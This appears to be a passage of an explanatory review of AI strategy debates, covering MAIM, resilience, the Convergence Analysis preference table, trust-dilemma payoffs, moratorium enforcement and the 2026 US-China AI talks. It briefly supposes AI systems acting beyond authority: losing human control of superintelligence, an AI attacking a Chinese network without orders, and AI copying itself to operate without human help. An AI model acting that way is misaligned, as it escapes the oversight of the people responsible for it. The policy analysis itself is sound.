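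Patell and Guest look for ways to make it difficult or impossible for the US to trample on other countries' sovereignty. The US could write respect for that sovereignty into the rules that govern how its AI systems behave, or use hardware that prevents them from having certain capabilities. More speculatively, it could build "active shields", weapons that stay locked unless an enemy attacks first. It could even set up its military data centres to shut down if it struck first.

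These ideas would be very hard to carry out. Active shields would work only if the rival could inspect them, they made up a large part of the American arsenal, and neither side could make them register a false attack or miss a real one. The US might also secretly build other weapons without the locks. Patell and Guest accept that restraint would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the US would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. They think it has a better chance with an uncertain rival, which seems much closer to China's position.

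### Making an attack less useful

The US could also make its AI industry harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The US would make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller want the US to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

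Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar. He wants the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, learn more about each other's programmes and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting data centres and preparing society for disruption.

These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only if each country's AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. Protection would make a limited attack less useful and so less tempting. But if China could no longer slow an American project by hacking it, it would have to accept the American lead, protect its own forces or do something far more violent. It might also attack early, before the US had finished protecting its data centres. Protection is therefore safer if the US also limits its military aims than if it openly seeks dominance.

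### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the disagreement is about what leaders will believe. Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments will see a large disadvantage in AI as a national emergency. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could impose its will. He reported in February 2026 that, according to most accounts, Chinese experts also saw the competition as gradual and thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best models.

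That is fairly good evidence against an attack in the near future, but Mazarr admits that a sudden leap could change minds. This is easier to imagine after Amodei's warning in September that progress had sped up drastically since the summer.

The experts also mean different things when they ask whether an attack could work. Mazarr means an attack on hundreds of targets, which might cripple a national AI programme. Hendrycks and his co-authors include hidden sabotage that ruins a training run. Sabotage is much easier, but it might gain China only a few months. Those months would matter a lot if China was close behind or needed time to protect its submarines, but very little if it was years behind.

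Whether an attack would stay limited is harder to judge, because there are few useful precedents. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This shows that states will treat data centres as military targets, but Iran was already in conflict with the US, and the buildings were not on American soil. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas would be a much greater provocation. Covert sabotage is more likely to stay limited, since the victim may not know who did it and can choose not to respond.

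A war could also start over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. In around a third of the more recent Intelligence Rising games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw China seize Taiwan's chip factories by force, mainly because of the competition for computing power. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. China already claims the island, so the race could add to its leaders' reasons to fight even if they didn't believe in decisive advantage or see any use in bombing American data centres.

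## How the report weighs racing against cooperation and a moratorium

Martin and colleagues keep Strategic Advantage as an option because cooperation or a moratorium might do worse. They compare the three plans in a table that varies how soon TAI arrives and how hard it is to align.

### The preference table

The report calls timelines short if transformative AI (TAI) is less than 5 years away, medium if it is 5 to 20 years away, and long if it is more than 20. The report also rates alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. Today's training methods are enough to align AI at levels up to 3, and experimental methods are enough up to level 7. At levels 8 to 10, alignment either requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

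The original is a heat map with finer gradations, but the text around it gives roughly these preferences:

| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development, or Strategic Advantage around levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative Development |
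| Hard (8–10) | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

Martin and colleagues favor Cooperative Development whenever there is plenty of time, because regulators can learn and scientists may find new ways to align AI. If alignment is very hard and time is short, they prefer a moratorium, because they see a "suicide race" in which it doesn't matter who builds transformative AI first. They judge Strategic Advantage best when there is too little time for regulation and treaties to work but the winner could still control what it builds.

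The top left corner of the table is an exception. If TAI is extremely close, Convergence Analysis leans towards a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse. The report's example of an "extremely short" timeline was 2027, then two or three years away. The table therefore also points away from a race for someone who now expects TAI within two or three years.

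To fill in the table, Martin and colleagues assume that all three plans are feasible and that China might engage in good faith. Many supporters of Strategic Advantage would reject the second assumption, since distrust of China is one of their main reasons to race.

The report also assumes that the reader starts out roughly indifferent among the plans, which it admits is unrealistic. Its table therefore shows only how timelines and alignment difficulty should shift a preference, and leaves out the danger of war. The report lets readers decide how much they dislike Strategic Advantage to begin with, but says that someone who strongly dislikes it because it could cause a global conflict should still dislike it less when alignment is easier and timelines are shorter.

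### Adding the danger of war

The danger of war probably varies across the table, since a rival has most to fear when AI progresses fast and spreads slowly. Marking Strategic Advantage down by the same amount everywhere would be the simplest way to account for the danger, but it would miss this variation. Martin and colleagues expect faster progress around TAI if timelines are short, so the danger may be greatest in the left-hand column, where Strategic Advantage otherwise looks strongest.

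Suppose someone scores Strategic Advantage two points above Cooperative Development on short timelines and three points below it on long ones. If the risk of war lowers Strategic Advantage's score by one point on both timelines, it still scores higher than Cooperative Development on short ones. If the risk lowers its score by three points on short timelines, because a fast race frightens rivals more, it scores lower on both.

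Martin and colleagues don't make this argument, and there are reasons to doubt it. A very fast race gives a rival less time to notice and plan an attack. Cooperative Development also carries some danger of war in the same conditions, because Chinese leaders might be afraid if American companies pulled far ahead, whatever strategy the US said it was following. Only the extra danger that racing adds should count against Strategic Advantage, and that could be much smaller than the total.

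### Choosing without knowing how hard alignment is

The table is easiest to use for someone who knows how hard alignment is and when TAI will arrive, but nobody does. In the comments on the report, one reader argued that this uncertainty favours a moratorium, because an unnecessary pause delays the benefits of AI, while building misaligned AI could be catastrophic. Even a modest chance that alignment is hard might therefore justify a pause.

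The same reader thought the report underrated the harm of speeding up an arms race. Racing would make sense only for a country confident that alignment is easy, that it would win, and that its victory would be better than its rival's.

One of the report's authors replied that the arms race is a very significant downside, but that "All 3 plans have enormous downsides", so massive risks don't disqualify a plan. The author thinks American control of AI would be better than Chinese control, but that this could justify a race only if there were also good evidence that an arms race was coming anyway.

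The author conceded that a model with full probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more than the table does, especially for someone who thinks short timelines or hard alignment fairly likely. But a half-successful moratorium could be the worst outcome if careful developers lost their lead and a reckless one built misaligned AI before the careful ones had defences against it.

Every plan could end in disaster, so a reader choosing between them needs to know how likely each disaster is. Martin and colleagues don't estimate the probability of war under any of the three.

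### Could cooperation turn into a race?

Supporters of Cooperative Development disagree about who should build the defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, mostly wants private developers to do it. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines a responsible company building defensive AI for the government and deploying it in parts of the economy that dangerous AI might otherwise take over. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, stresses defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, as well as AI advice that helps governments make better decisions.

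None of them expects to keep dangerous AI from spreading forever. They want to lengthen the time between careful developers getting a dangerous capability and reckless ones getting it. The plan should make war less likely because no single country is trying to dominate the others. Martin and colleagues also hope AI forecasting tools could help governments defuse crises, and want humans to keep control of important decisions for as long as possible.

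But they warn that national versions of the plan could turn into Strategic Advantage if countries don't coordinate. This is most likely if the leading projects are all in one country, such as the US, and its government ends up controlling the technology. American officials might sincerely describe these systems as defensive while Chinese officials see them as the start of a monopoly.

### Would a moratorium need military force?

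Governments could agree in advance to start a moratorium when AI crosses some threshold, such as the ability to copy itself and operate without human help, or to automate AI research. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal, calls for a 20-year moratorium, then resuming development with better science and institutions.

A moratorium that every country obeyed would remove the motive for a preventive attack, because nobody would be approaching a decisive advantage. The difficulty is enforcing it against a country that refuses to comply. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). He wanted them to fear a violation of the moratorium more than a shooting war. Such an airstrike would be a preventive attack, which is what opponents of racing fear a race would provoke.

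Katzke and Futerman reply that governments may not need such strong enforcement. Once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be, the prospect of war may be enough to keep them from racing. This argument is convincing for leaders who agree about the danger, but less so for a government that thinks it can control ASI and that nobody would dare to attack it.

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but they expect enforcement to matter more. In *Against racing to AGI*, they write that enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps respond to fairly small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point and admit there are few concrete proposals. Sanctions would be much safer than airstrikes, but a country that expected to dominate the world might be willing to endure them.

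It would also be hard to decide what to control. One commenter on the three-plan report thought that better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous AI on personal computers, so a moratorium would require governments to monitor all of those computers. Another compared restricting chips to restricting pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals use to make methamphetamine. Governments can restrict it fairly well, but some still gets through. Similar leakage of chips would be acceptable only if building ASI takes thousands of them rather than a handful.

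Finally, a badly planned end to a moratorium could bring back the danger of war in a worse form. If chips keep improving while frontier research stops, developers could make a sudden leap once governments lift the restrictions, and nothing makes rivals fear each other more than a sudden leap.

### Changing plans

Cooperative Development is the easiest plan to leave. Governments can tighten its rules until it becomes a moratorium, or nationalise the labs and start to race. Moving from a moratorium to Cooperative Development may also be possible, but moving from a moratorium to a race seems infeasible to Martin and colleagues. Leaving a race is very difficult because rivals no longer trust each other.

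The report therefore suggests Cooperative Development as the default for people who are unsure. One of the best arguments against racing early is that a government that cooperates for a year and learns that cooperation is hopeless can still race, though it may have lost some of its lead. But keeping the option to race later has a drawback, because China knows that the US could switch and may prepare for it.

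### The trust dilemma

Supporters of racing often assume that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to ASI is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
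|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Suppose the US thinks China will restrain itself with probability *p*. If the US also restrains itself, its expected payoff is 10*p*. If it races, it gets 2 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 + *p*. Restraint is better if 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

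The US could therefore be fairly suspicious of China and still do better by holding back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could make an agreement work, because each side needs only enough confidence to pass the threshold.

However, the result depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, restraint would be the better choice only if *p* were above 1/2. If a lone racer got 12, racing would be better at every value of *p*, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

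Much of the disagreement about racing is about the expected payoff to a country that races alone. Katzke and Futerman think it is low because that country could provoke a war, lose control of its ASI, or hand a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Supporters of Strategic Advantage put more weight on the benefits of dominance. If nuclear deterrence would survive, as Fearon argues, an attack on the lone racer would be less likely, but winning would also be worth less because the winner couldn't disarm its rivals.

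Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government that cares only about its own survival would race. The US thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its ASI. If it doesn't build ASI, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. Racing therefore halves the chance of disaster, as the US sees it. But if an agreement cut the 20 percent chance to 5 percent, restraint would be safer.

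The agreement would have to let each side check the other's compliance without learning too much else. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare largely because inspections good enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about an agreement on ASI because its data centres would be hard to hide, and because ASI doesn't exist yet, so no economy depends on it.

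They accept that this could change if developers learned to train ASI across many smaller sites or with much less computing power. Data centres are also hard to inspect because a company can use similar chips to serve customers and to train its next model. An inspector would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were, which makes inspections more intrusive.

### What if China races anyway?

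*Against racing to AGI* reaches the trust dilemma by starting from the racers' own view of the game and changing it in three steps:

| | Both restrain themselves | Lone racer | Lone restrainer | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

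Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to a mutual race because it would make several disasters more likely, including preventive war, misuse and the loss of human control. Solving alignment would prevent only some of them. A race would also undermine safety research. Testing a model for dangerous abilities does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping when it finds them. And if AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models.

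The report then lowers the payoff for racing alone because a small lead may not be decisive. In a later post for Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that supporters of racing seldom explain what the US would do with a lead that fell short of domination. In the 1950s, the US didn't use its large nuclear advantage to attack the Soviet Union. If it was also unwilling to use a temporary lead in AI, it could take on the dangers of a race and end up in another nuclear standoff, with both countries worse off than before.

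The last step matters more than it seems to, because the case against racing requires cooperation to bring large benefits as well as racing to bring large dangers. Before that step, a country does better by racing if its rival races, and no worse if its rival holds back, so racing is still the safer choice. Restraint can be the better choice only when mutual restraint is worth more than winning alone. With the final numbers, it is better if the chance that the rival will hold back is above 1/3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the point about the last step depends only on which numbers are larger.

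The best reply from defenders of racing is that China may race whatever the US does. Most of the dangers would then exist even if the US held back. By racing too, the US would add a little to them and greatly reduce the chance that China dominates the world.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no country is certain to race, and that China is more likely to race if the US does. They cite 2025 research that found no good evidence that China was racing to build AGI. They also observe that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. If no race has started, the US could cause one by insisting that it is inevitable.

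This is a good answer to people who treat a Chinese race as inevitable. It would be much weaker if China had clearly begun to race and wouldn't stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what the US should do if it were certain of that. By their own table, the US should race, since 1 is better than 0, but they suspect the table may understate the danger of human extinction. The author who replied to comments on the three-plan report also made racing depend on good evidence that a race was probably unavoidable. The two sides are closer here than they look, and differ mainly over how much evidence the US should demand before it gives up on cooperation.

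### The US-China talks of 2026

The 2026 talks between the US and China are some of the best evidence so far about whether cooperation is possible. During President Trump's visit to China in May, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue would be the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

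In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and no major military operation should start without a human. Mateusz notes that the two countries had already agreed not to put nuclear weapons under AI control, so the new understanding extends an older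 one. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

These agreements could make an accidental war less likely. If an AI system attacked a Chinese network without orders, for example, American officials could use the incident channel to explain what happened before China retaliated. But a human could still order a disarming first strike, so the Shenzhen understanding does little to reduce the fear of decisive advantage.

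Neither country agreed to slow down. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week. Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (AsiaOne).

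The talks therefore somewhat support Martin and colleagues' assumption that the US and China can engage with each other on AI. They are much weaker evidence that either country would accept limits on its most advanced AI. A crisis channel is a small commitment that doesn't require either side to give up a lead. The hard part of the trust dilemma is convincing each country that the other has stopped racing, and the two governments haven't yet said that they want to stop.
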